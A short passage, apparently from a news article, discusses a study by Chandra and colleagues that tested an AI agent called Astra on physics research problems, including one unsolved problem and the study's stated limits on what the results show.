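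The one problem Astra missed may make it look weaker than it is. The problem showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The contributor's solution contains fractional derivatives and a time delay, which many physicists would not expect from the wording. None of the five agents in the study solved it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem "unfair", but kept it because researchers often have to make sense of imprecise data. They also used ordinary consumer scaffolds and gave no feedback during the runs, so the result is not an upper limit on what Astra can do.

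None of this shows that Astra can do a physicist's whole job. The problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result. A physicist first has to decide which question is worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.
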